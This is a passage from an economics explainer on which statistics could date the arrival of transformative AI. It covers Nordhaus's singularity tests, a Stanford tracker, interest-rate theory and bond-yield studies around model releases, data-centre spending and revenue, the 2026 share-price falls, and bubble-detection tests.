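The gap among young workers can date only an early and local effect, and only to somewhere between 2022 and 2024. It may be more useful as a warning, because a student can act on it years before national unemployment changes. A spread to older workers would make the effect more than local, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab already sees muted signs of the same pattern up to age 34. Goldman puts US call-centre employment at 39% below its trend, which shows how large the effect could become in a single occupation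 while the national figures barely change.

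## Growth, productivity and interest rates as markers

AI would have to change how fast the whole economy grows to meet the Industrial Revolution standard for being transformative. Output per worker should rise even if displaced workers soon find other jobs. Growth and productivity are therefore the most direct markers of transformation, but they are probably late ones, since computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Interest rates could move years earlier, because lenders and borrowers act on what they expect.

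### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus worked out how economic statistics should behave in the run-up to explosive growth. A January 2017 draft gives the reasoning and results (Nordhaus, 2017). He defines an economic singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI make growth accelerate without limit, and he dates it to when the economy starts growing by more than 20% a year.

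Cheap computing can't cause this alone, because production also needs workers, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily "information capital", such as computers and software, can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. If it is above one, firms respond to cheaper computers by buying so many more that computers take a growing share of total costs. If it is below one, that share shrinks, and the slow-growing supply of labour eventually limits economic growth.

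In Nordhaus's model, output grows at the rate

g(Y) = α × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) × g(L)

where α is capital's share of income, g(A) is the rate at which capital improves, g(K) is the rate at which its quantity grows, and g(L) is the growth of labour. Suppose labour is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and its quantity grows by 5%. Output then grows by 6% a year if α is 0.4, and by 12% if α is 0.8. The extra output also pays for more capital, which raises g(K), so growth keeps accelerating.

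In a simulation by Nordhaus, growth became extremely rapid only after about 70 years, assuming constant labour, capital that improved by 10% a year and an elasticity of substitution between the two of 1.25. Wages rose faster and faster, even though workers' share of income shrank towards zero. His model therefore gives no reason to treat falling wages as a sign of transformative AI.

He derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

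| Test | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | The mechanism needs it | Ambiguous: estimates are close to one |
| Productivity growth is rising | This is the main consequence of the mechanism | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Machines replace labour in production | Positive: up almost half a point a year since 2000 |
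| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Information capital multiplies quickly | Negative: the ratio had slowly fallen since 1960 |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Firms switch to the input that improves fastest | Positive, but slow |
| Productivity is accelerating outside the IT industries | Gains that statisticians miss in IT should show up in the industries that use it | Negative |

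Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results and concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the recent rate of increase, 0.47 percentage points a year, the US would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach a comparable share.

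The extrapolated dates are much less certain than the negative result on productivity. They depend on capital continuing to replace labour at the same pace, but Nordhaus sees no reason why the elasticity of substitution between the two should stay constant. AI that could do many more kinds of work would presumably raise it. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one reader objected that Nordhaus had relatively little data, mostly from a short period, and that his model made strong assumptions about technological change.

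He also warns that the two most obvious signs, faster productivity growth and a rising capital share, are not enough to show that AI is the cause. Productivity can accelerate for other reasons, and some of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement errors.

Published lists of "Nordhaus's six tests" differ, so anyone using them to settle a bet should write them out. The forum's summary includes falling prices of capital goods and accelerating wages, but omits the elasticity and the test for mismeasured productivity.

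### The Transformation Tracker

The Transformation Tracker, presented in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), covers 12 American indicators with monthly updates. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital.

They dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. They dropped unmeasured productivity for a similar reason, because the standard accounts exclude it by definition, but they hope to add an estimate later.

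The Stanford researchers object to the ratio of capital to output as a marker because they disagree with Nordhaus, who expected it to rise. They agree that some kinds of capital may multiply before automation raises output much, but they expect each unit of capital to produce more and more once automation is extensive, which would make the ratio fall. Because the ratio could move either way, it can't have a sensible threshold.

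The tracker also includes output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use, electricity generation and a less familiar measure, the network-adjusted private capital share. This share is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would make the product, its components and the machines that make them, with no paid labour at any stage. The tracker follows the share for electronics and for the industry where it is highest.

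The researchers grade each indicator as follows:

1. They arrange the indicator so that a rise points towards transformation. They convert any share s into log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), because a share can't go below 0% or above 100%, and log-odds have no such limits.
2. They fit a straight-line trend to the data from the start of the series, usually 1997, to 2019. The fitted model also describes how long departures from the trend tend to last.
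3. They use the model to simulate many alternative histories and fit a new trend to each of them. This allows for the possibility that the original estimate of the trend was wrong.
4. For each new trend, they simulate the years after 2019 as if the trend had gone flat in 2010. The simulated values vary around the level that the trend line had reached in that year.
5. They compare a one-year average of the real data with the same average in the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th is mild evidence. At or below the 20th percentile the evidence is contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

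On 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence.

| Indicator | Reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest industry | Neutral |
| Primary energy consumption | Neutral |
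| Real interest rate, 10-year | Mild |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild |
| Electricity generation | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets | Strong |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that neither hours worked nor the amount of capital can explain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in its June update that seven indicators showed no evidence of transformation in May, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation in May or June.

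### How far luck and old trends explain the readings

A tracker with 12 indicators has 12 chances to give a false alarm. Suppose that no real change is under way and that each indicator independently has a 5% chance of reaching the 95th percentile. The chance that none does is 0.95¹², or 54%, and the chance that exactly one does is 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹, or 34%. That leaves about 12%, so roughly one check in eight would show two or more strong readings by luck.

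The mild readings are harder to dismiss as luck. Chance alone would typically put two or three of the 12 indicators at or above the 80th percentile, but six were there in July. If the indicators were independent, the chance of six or more would be about 2%.

The indicators aren't independent, though. The statistics for output and both kinds of productivity draw on the same national accounts. A surge in software investment raises both software's share of software and R&D capital and the combined share of software and R&D in all fixed assets. Electricity is part of energy use.

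Correlation between indicators can make two or more strong readings either more or less likely. If the 12 indicators formed six pairs that always moved together, the chance of at least two strong readings would rise to 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. If all 12 moved together, it would fall to 5%. The 12% figure is therefore only a rough guide. It also applies to a single check, and a tracker updated monthly has more opportunities to cross a threshold by chance, even if most of the data change slowly.

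The flat trend after 2010 matters more than any of this. Take a share that stood at 30% in 1997 and has risen by 0.3 points every year since. Its trend line reaches 33.9% in 2010, so the simulations for later years centre on 33.9%. If they have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their 95th percentile is about 36.4%. The real share reaches 36.9% in 2020, which counts as strong evidence two years before ChatGPT's launch, although the share is rising no faster than it did in 1998. (The example leaves out the conversion to log-odds, which would change little.)

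The Stanford researchers chose this baseline because they regard a persistent trend as evidence. That makes sense if the question is whether the economy is heading towards one in which capital replaces most labor. Capital's share would have to rise from 40% to 100%, and it could do so steadily.

Dating the onset, however, requires a structural break, meaning a lasting change in a statistic's trend. The tracker's notes describe both of the strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, so neither shows that anything changed after 2022. Someone could use the same data for dating by extending the old trend to the present, instead of flattening it, and counting only values well above that line.

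Flattening has the opposite effect on a falling series. Real interest rates mostly fell between 1997 and 2019, so they had to climb back above their 2010 trend level to count as even mild evidence. Their reading is therefore probably more informative than the two strong ones, provided that rising rates are a sign of AI-driven growth.

### Growth and productivity so far

Neither output nor productivity had broken out of its normal range by mid-2026. American productivity has picked up lately, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth so far to be small. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, so a large effect on the whole economy was still unlikely.

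These findings are compatible with the tracker's neutral readings, because a real pickup can still fall within ordinary variation. The Fed staff's argument is based on timing, which is often the best available evidence about causes when only one national series exists. A productivity marker should therefore require the acceleration to start after AI use became widespread, and ideally to be greatest in the industries that use AI most.

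GDP has its own weakness as a marker because it counts the building of AI as well as the benefits of using it. Capital spending by five technology companies came to 2.3% of American GDP in the first nine months of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). To the extent that the equipment is made in the United States, such spending can raise GDP growth before AI has made anyone more productive. Productivity is therefore a safer marker for dating AI's effects on work.

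The threshold should depend on the size of the change we want to date. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models what the statistics would be in 2030 if AI took over different amounts of cognitive work.

| Outcome by 2030 | Modest change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Up by less than half a point | 15% a year |
| Unemployment | Up by a tenth of a point | Almost one in five cognitive workers |
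| Labour's share of income | Not a distinctive change | Down from 60% to 45% |

No GDP growth threshold could reliably identify the modest case, because growth varies by more than half a percentage point from year to year even without AI. The extreme case, in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, would be unmistakable. Its 15% growth rate is also the threshold in a public bet on transformative AI.

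When Korinek and his co-authors surveyed American adults, the median answers matched a "substantial" scenario in which GDP rises by 8% by 2030 and cognitive employment falls by 4%. That GDP gain is about two points a year over four years. An economy can gain that much for a year or two by recovering from a recession, so a threshold at this level would have to require gains that last longer than a normal recovery.

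Labour's share of income may distinguish the scenarios better if it is judged by how fast it falls. The Stanford indicator already reads "strong" because of an old trend, but that trend is slow. Capital's share in Nordhaus's data rose by about half a percentage point a year, whereas in the extreme case labour's share falls by 15 points in about four years, or nearly four points a year. A threshold such as a fall of two points a year for two years running would exclude the old trend, though it would still need a check that profits weren't simply rebounding after a slump.

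All these statistics can also miss benefits that people don't pay for. If a free chatbot replaces a paid tutor and the pupil learns just as much, GDP may even fall. The omission is unlikely to hide growth of 15%, but it could delay the date when a smaller effect shows up in the data.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

In the essay *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation, would rise before transformative AI arrived if investors expected it soon. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors collectively know.

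People like to spread their spending over time, so someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today and may want to borrow. If most people feel that way, fewer will lend and more will want to borrow, so interest rates rise. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in ten years has no reason to save either. Expecting transformative AI, whether good or bad, should therefore raise interest rates.

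In its simplest form, the relationship is

r ≈ ρ + p + γg

where r is the real interest rate and ρ measures impatience, the extent to which people prefer to consume now. The term p is the chance each year of an event that makes savings worthless, such as human extinction, and g is expected growth in consumption per person. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Uncertainty about future income pulls the other way, because it makes people save as a precaution.

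Let ρ be 1%, γ be 1 and p be zero. If people expect consumption to grow by 1.5% a year, the real interest rate is 2.5%. If they are certain that it will grow by 15% a year, the rate is 16%. If they expect 1.5% growth but also a 2% annual chance of extinction, the rate is 4.5%.

In 2023 real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood. In the second case, an investor who recognized the error could profit by betting that rates would rise.

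But low rates can't rule out a modest chance of explosive growth. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that consumption immediately starts growing by 15% a year, and a 90% chance that it keeps growing by 1.5%. With the same assumptions as before, the yield on a 30-year bond is only about 2.8%, which is much less than a tenth of the way from 2.5% to 16%.

This happens because investors value the bond almost entirely for the case in which they stay relatively poor. In the boom, its payment would be worth almost nothing to people whose consumption had grown about 66-fold. The chance of a boom therefore lowers the bond's price by at most about 10%, which over 30 years adds only a third of a percentage point to the annual yield. An increase that small would be very hard to notice among the other things that move bond markets.

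A low long-term rate is thus good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely, but weak evidence that they have ruled it out. As a marker, the interest rate is therefore prone to misses until investors are nearly convinced that explosive growth is coming.

Economists also disagree about whether the link between growth and rates holds in practice. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow et al., 2023), a later academic version of the argument, draws on standard asset-pricing theory. It finds that medium-term real rates are higher in countries where people expect faster growth. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a modest or even negative relationship.

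Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. The formula linking growth to interest rates treats future consumption as more of what people already buy. If AI instead brought treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more now to afford them, and rates could fall.

Nordhaus also expected a fall, with the return on capital and real interest rates dropping to zero as superintelligent capital accumulated. The Stanford researchers expect the opposite, because they think each additional unit of capital would become more productive. Their reasoning fits the late stages of Nordhaus's own model better, since output per unit of capital rises there. Still, interest rates are a poor marker for settling a bet, because people who take explosive growth seriously disagree about which way rates would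 move.

### How bond yields respond to AI news

The theory implies that yields should jump when investors learn that AI is progressing faster than they thought. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tested this on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell instead.

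Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model, and persisted for about six weeks afterwards. Yields on inflation-protected bonds followed the same pattern, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the fall.

Since many other things move bond yields, Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with yield changes around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Within 15 trading days of a release, a movement as large as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of different bonds they examined. For a 30-day window, the figure was 13%. A second test, which shifted the whole series of yields forwards and backwards in time, gave 8% and 15% respectively. The evidence for an effect is therefore moderate,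 and stronger for the shorter window.

They then used the forecasting site Metaculus to sort good news about AI progress from bad. The site's median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release in 17 cases and later in 13. Yields fell clearly only in the first group. This difference makes coincidence less likely but the direction more puzzling, since the simple theory predicts that good news about progress will raise yields.

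Taken at face value, the formula for interest rates would mean that an average release led investors to expect about 0.05 percentage points less consumption growth a year, or to lower their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome could be extinction, or an economy so rich that money no longer matters.

Andrews and Farboodi tested the second possibility by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that mature on the same day. Both would become worthless after such an outcome, so a change in its probability should affect their prices in the same proportion and leave the ratio between them unchanged. Around the releases, the ratio rose for bonds with about nine or more years left to maturity, so changing fears of extinction or hopes of limitless wealth can't be the only explanation.

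They discuss three other explanations that would let yields fall while investors expected faster growth:

- AI may enrich people who own shares, and leave the households whose saving determines bond prices expecting to consume less.
- The gains may go to wealthy people who save much of their income, and whose savings raise the demand for safe assets.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

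The asset manager PIMCO similarly thinks AI could lower interest rates over the medium term, through precautionary saving and better expectations for public finances, even if it raises growth in the longer run.

There is little evidence that AI news made American government debt look safer. If it had, the price of insurance against a default should have fallen around releases. Andrews and Farboodi saw no strong pattern in that price, apart from some movement early in the period around the more promising releases. They also found little systematic response in the share price of the chipmaker NVIDIA or in the S&P 500 index. That is odd if the releases were important economic news, but shares are volatile enough that a moderate response could go unnoticed.

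Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied a larger set of 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones. Across all 47, the effect was roughly zero.

Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains of AI more widely, or to prompt more firms to borrow for investment. But open and closed models are similar technology, and Björkegren accepts that release dates may have coincided with other market movements. His results did not differ meaningfully with how the Metaculus forecast moved, which is hard to reconcile with the split that Andrews and Farboodi report. Their results were similar when they added Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models, to their sample.

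The size of the effect is another reason for caution. By Björkegren's calculation, an earlier version of the estimates implied that model releases in 2023 and 2024 had together left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, at a time when yields averaged about 4.25%. Such a large effect from a few releases seems implausible, especially before AI had visibly affected national productivity.

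### Other reasons for high yields

The tracker's mild evidence from interest rates is hard to attribute to AI, as is a rise in unemployment. Governments that borrow heavily must offer lenders more, so growing public debt can raise real yields even if nobody expects AI to change the economy. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, blames President Trump's tariffs and the Iran war for higher energy costs and higher interest rates. Storm also describes AI as a bubble with disappointing effects on productivity, and so sees no contradiction between high rates and slow growth.

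AI could raise interest rates without transforming the economy. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for the same savings, which can push rates up. Their borrowing reflects what they hope to earn from AI, and rates could fall again if they earned less than that.

Some comparisons would help separate these causes. Yields on inflation-protected bonds exclude most of the direct effect of expected inflation, though a central bank that raises rates to fight inflation will lift these yields too. If public debt were the main cause, yields should rise most in the countries with the worst public finances, while an expected worldwide growth boom should also raise them in countries with little debt. Professional growth forecasts should also rise if investors are betting on a boom.

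Even a rule with all these conditions would need to specify whether a rise or a fall in real yields counts. The Stanford tracker counts only a rise as evidence of transformation, but yields have so far tended to fall around the releases of closed models, which have mostly been the most advanced ones.

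## Investment booms and share-price frenzies as markers

Like interest rates, share prices depend on expectations, but they move much further and attract more attention. A market frenzy is a rapid rise in share prices and investment driven by expectations about a technology. It can begin years before the technology changes how anyone works, so it marks when expectations changed rather than when the technology affected production.

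A textbook formula for the value of a share makes this clear:

P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return that investors require, and g is the rate at which they expect the dividend to grow. If D is $1, r is 8% and g is 4%, the share is worth $25. If investors start to expect growth of 6%, it is worth $50, although the company makes and sells exactly what it did before. A fall in r from 8% to 6% would also double the price, so even a doubling doesn't prove that anyone has changed their mind about the technology. Levanon (2026), in *Economic Outlook*, describes recent share prices in similar terms. Investors are paying partly for value that AI has yet to add to measured GDP.

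People use "AI boom" to refer to companies' spending on building AI, their revenue from customers, or their share prices. These can move separately, so anyone betting on a boom has to specify which one they mean.

### Spending on data centres

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had combined capital spending of $241 billion in 2024 and were on course for more than $400 billion in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025). Timothy B. Lee, who wrote its spending forecast, put a 75% chance on the total passing $500 billion in 2026. Morales (2026) reports in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* that the expected figure was $745 billion by July. After the November elections, the research firm Capital Economics expected about $800 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion for 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026).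 Counts differ in which companies they include, especially Oracle, so a dollar threshold needs to specify the companies it covers.

The same five companies have also signed contracts for years ahead. In October 2026 these comprised $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet's commitments alone exceeded $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Some of these commitments, such as Amazon's content deals, are unrelated to data centres.

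This total isn't comparable with one year's spending. Oracle had signed $260 billion of leases that had yet to begin, and they generally run for 15 to 19 years, according to CNA's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*. Spread over 17 years, that is about $15 billion a year. A company could therefore push its total commitments over a threshold by signing longer leases, without building anything more.

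Commitments do reveal a boom earlier than reported debt, because companies don't record a lease as a liability until the building is ready to use. In August, the five companies' unstarted leases were nearly four times the lease liabilities on their balance sheets. Another sign of the boom's scale is that free cash flow, the money left over from a company's operations after capital spending, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta.

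Heavy spending isn't necessarily speculative. Lee reports that the heads of Meta and Microsoft say they are racing to fill orders customers have already placed. But some of those customers are AI companies that pay with investors' money, so their orders may depend on expectations too.

Data-centre investment has raised US GDP by much less than the amount spent. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, which is more than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the effect of the spending above its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 this excess was 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of it went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards US output. The construction boom had raised GDP by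 only about 0.3%. Rising share prices also make shareholders richer and more willing to spend, and including this brought the estimated effect to 0.6%.

Furman also produced a much more dramatic figure. In September 2025 he calculated that without investment in data centres and information technology, growth in the first half of that year would have been 0.1% at an annual rate (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). That calculation removes one kind of spending from the accounts and leaves everything else unchanged. The 2026 model also removes the related imports and allows for the higher interest rates that the boom brings, which discourage other building. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

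A bet made in 2025 that "AI accounts for most of US growth" could have won if settled by simple subtraction and lost if settled by the model. Careless wording makes such bets even harder to settle. CBS News cites Federal Reserve researchers for AI-related spending of roughly 20% of GDP, eight times Furman's share, but the 20% figure is probably a share of GDP growth.

GDP would be just as unhelpful for dating the end of the boom. In Furman's model, if construction stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. He treats the model as one approach among several, and a fall in share prices could do more harm if it frightened lenders. But on these numbers a bust could happen without a recession, so the spending itself would be a better guide to when it began.

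### Revenue from customers

Revenue is closer to an effect on production, because somebody has decided that AI is worth paying for. It has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. They had reached $100 billion by July. (Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.)

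Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, underestimated AI companies' revenue. Its largest AI company has annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual annualized revenue was about $65 billion. Todd may have guessed too high, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year.

Revenue growth is the best evidence that the boom rests partly on real demand, because investors can't inflate revenue as easily as they can share prices. In late 2025, OpenAI expected to finish the year at about $20 billion of annualised revenue, and Anthropic had reported almost $7 billion in October. On these figures, their combined revenue had nearly quadrupled in well under a year.

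Investment in AI can itself produce some of the industry's revenue. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested billions of dollars in young companies that buy its chips, a practice critics call circular financing. If Nvidia invests $1 billion in a company that spends it all on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's revenue rises by $1 billion even though Nvidia supplied the money. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, replied that Nvidia was financing genuine demand (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'*, 2026). The financing may be circular and the demand still genuine, since a data centre built with a supplier's money can fill up with paying customers. A revenue marker should therefore count only sales to customers outside the AI industry, which also avoids counting a dollar twice when a start-up resells another company's model.

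The combined total also hides large differences between companies. OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's doubled, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. In December, RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026) cited a newspaper report that OpenAI was behind its fourth-quarter targets and had struggled to increase sales since the third quarter. The date set by a threshold based on OpenAI alone would have depended on how well one product sold.

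Revenue of $100 billion equals about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. It is also small compared with the cost of construction. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that major AI companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s to justify spending at the current pace. He considers revenue that high very unlikely. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to earn all of it within five years of July 2026, their revenue would have to grow by 82% a year (1.82⁵ ≈ 20). They have recently grown faster, but few companies keep growing that fast once they are large.

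Revenue from AI is a reasonable marker of deployment but a poor measure of transformation, because a firm may pay for AI that saves it nothing, or save far more than it pays.

### When good news for AI lowers share prices

In early February 2026, shares in software companies and suppliers of legal data fell steeply after Anthropic released add-ons for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work. Investors sold because they expected AI to work well enough for customers to use it in place of software they had been buying.

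Those investors were also acting on an expectation. OpenAI's Sam Altman said later in the year that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he had expected software businesses to be up for grabs "right away". People were slower to change what they buy and which tools they use than he had expected. Software shares can therefore fall long before the companies lose their customers, or even if they never do.

Chip shares can also fall on good news about AI. 金融界's *半导体“单边牛”崩塌* (2026), a Chinese report on the chip market, attributes a summer sell-off partly to the spread of open models that are cheaper to run and need less infrastructure. Cheaper AI should speed up adoption, but it may reduce the number of chips needed. A general share index combines gains and losses, so it can stay flat while investors completely change their minds about which companies AI will help. Anyone using share prices as a marker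 should therefore specify in advance which shares it covers and which way each group should move.

### The peak and fall of 2026

AI shares had risen for years by then. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. The seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

Two peaks followed in 2026, more than three months apart. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 of the world's largest chipmakers, reached its record on 22 June. In July it fell by 21%, its worst month since October 2008. Some of the selling was forced. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the AGI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to satisfy its lenders as its holdings lost value. Forced sales lower prices even if the fund's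 managers are as optimistic as ever.

The wider market peaked in early October. Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October, according to Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the steep fall in November to circular financing, a crisis in Nvidia's leadership, and the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, which investors expected to slow data-centre construction.

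That crisis began when reports about Huang's private life raised national-security concerns. He resigned a day after the board met to consider removing him, according to Mint's *Nvidia stock plunges 14% to over one-year low as Jensen Huang quits*. Some accounts wrongly say that Nvidia sacked him. The shares fell by as much as 14.3% on 12 November, the day of the announcement. Huang returned on 23 November, and the shares rose by 31.5%.

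Very little about AI had changed in those eleven days. "AI is still running on Nvidia gear today," the analyst Brian Colello said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia shares tumble after Jensen Huang resigns as CEO* (2026). Investors may have had good reason to worry, since Huang had about 60 people reporting directly to him and financed much of the industry. But they were worried about one company's management, and anyone using Nvidia's share price to date AI's progress would have recorded a collapse and a recovery that had other causes.

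On 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, closed almost 12% below its record, according to Daily Maverick (2026). By 1 December it was within 5.3% of the record, while Nvidia's share price, which had nearly halved, was about 34% below its own. On Friday 4 December the index fell again, losing 1.5% to end at 7,297, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). That left it roughly 7% below its record but still up 6.6% for the year. More shares in the index rose than fell that day, so the weight of the big AI companies caused the loss.

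Mint's *Has the AI bubble already burst?* (2026) compares the share-price falls of seven technology companies with the falls of 2000, when the dot-com boom in internet shares ended.

| Company | Fall from high to end of 2000 | Fall from high to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
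| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The averages are almost the same, 52% and 51%, but the comparison includes only companies that survived, which makes 2000 look milder than it was. The dot-com fall also continued. Cisco's share price halved again in the first three months of 2001, and a recession followed. In late 2026 the American economy still appeared robust.

### Testing for explosive prices

Almost anyone can spot a share-price frenzy in hindsight, but a bet on when one began needs a rule that gives the same date whoever applies it. The best-known statistical rule, which the economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (2015), identifies periods when prices rise faster the higher they already are.

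The test works as follows:

1. Choose a series that compares prices with something they should depend on. The original study used the ratio of the S&P 500 to its dividends, each month from 1871 to 2010.
2. Take a stretch of data that ends in the month of interest, and fit the equation Δyₜ = a + b × yₜ₋₁ + (recent changes in y) + error, where y is the ratio and Δyₜ is its change in month t.
3. Divide the estimate of b by its standard error. The result is large and positive when the growth looks explosive.
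4. Move the start of the stretch earlier and later, keeping the same final month, and repeat the calculation each time. Keep the largest result.
5. Simulate many series that wander at random, and apply the same steps to them. If the real result exceeds the simulated one in 95% of cases, count the month as explosive.
6. Repeat for every month. The frenzy begins in the first explosive month and ends when the result drops back below the limit.

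The coefficient b matters most in this test. If b is zero, the expected change is the same whether the ratio is 50 or 100, and the ratio follows a random walk. If b is 0.02 and a is zero, the expected rise is 1 when the ratio is 50 and 2 when it is 100. Investors who buy because prices have risen could produce this pattern.

Trying many starting points matters because an earlier boom and crash can hide a later boom. For example, if the data include both the rise and the fall of 2000, the average relationship may look quite stable. Each stretch still needs enough months for a reliable estimate. The suggested minimum, as a share of all T observations, is 0.01 + 1.8/√T, or about 30 months for 20 years of monthly data. The method also ignores very short episodes, since a random series will sometimes cross a 95% limit. One possible minimum length is the natural logarithm of T, which is between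 five and six months in this example.

The test dates the dot-com frenzy in the S&P 500 from November 1995 to August 2001. It uses only data available up to each month, so someone running it at the time could have identified the frenzy more than four years before prices peaked in March 2000. It can therefore help date the start of a frenzy, but it is nearly useless for predicting the end. The test also flags the crash of 2008–09, because a collapse in prices can look explosive too. A rule for dating frenzies should therefore also require rising prices.

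The result for AI would probably depend on which valuation measure is used. The Business Times reports that by late 2026 the S&P 500 was trading at about 17 times the earnings analysts expected for the coming year, its lowest ratio since 2023. By that measure, there was hardly a frenzy whose start could be dated. Daily Maverick, however, argues that the bubble is in the earnings. The economist Robert Shiller's ratio, which divides prices by average earnings over ten years, was almost 40% higher than four years earlier.

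Spending on AI can temporarily raise reported earnings because sellers and buyers record it at different times. Suppose Nvidia sells $10 billion of chips that cost it $3 billion to make. It records the whole sale immediately, for a profit of $7 billion. The buyer spreads the cost over the five years it expects to use the chips, so it deducts only $2 billion in the first year. Together the two companies report $5 billion of extra profit before anyone has paid to use the chips. The buyer deducts another $2 billion in each of the next four years, and must earn at least that much from the chips each year to avoid a loss on them. A test that compares share prices with current or expected earnings could therefore miss a frenzy in which the earnings depend on the boom. Prices relative to dividends or ten-year earnings are less affected, but they would also look high if the profits lasted.

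### Dating a frenzy by a doubling and a crash

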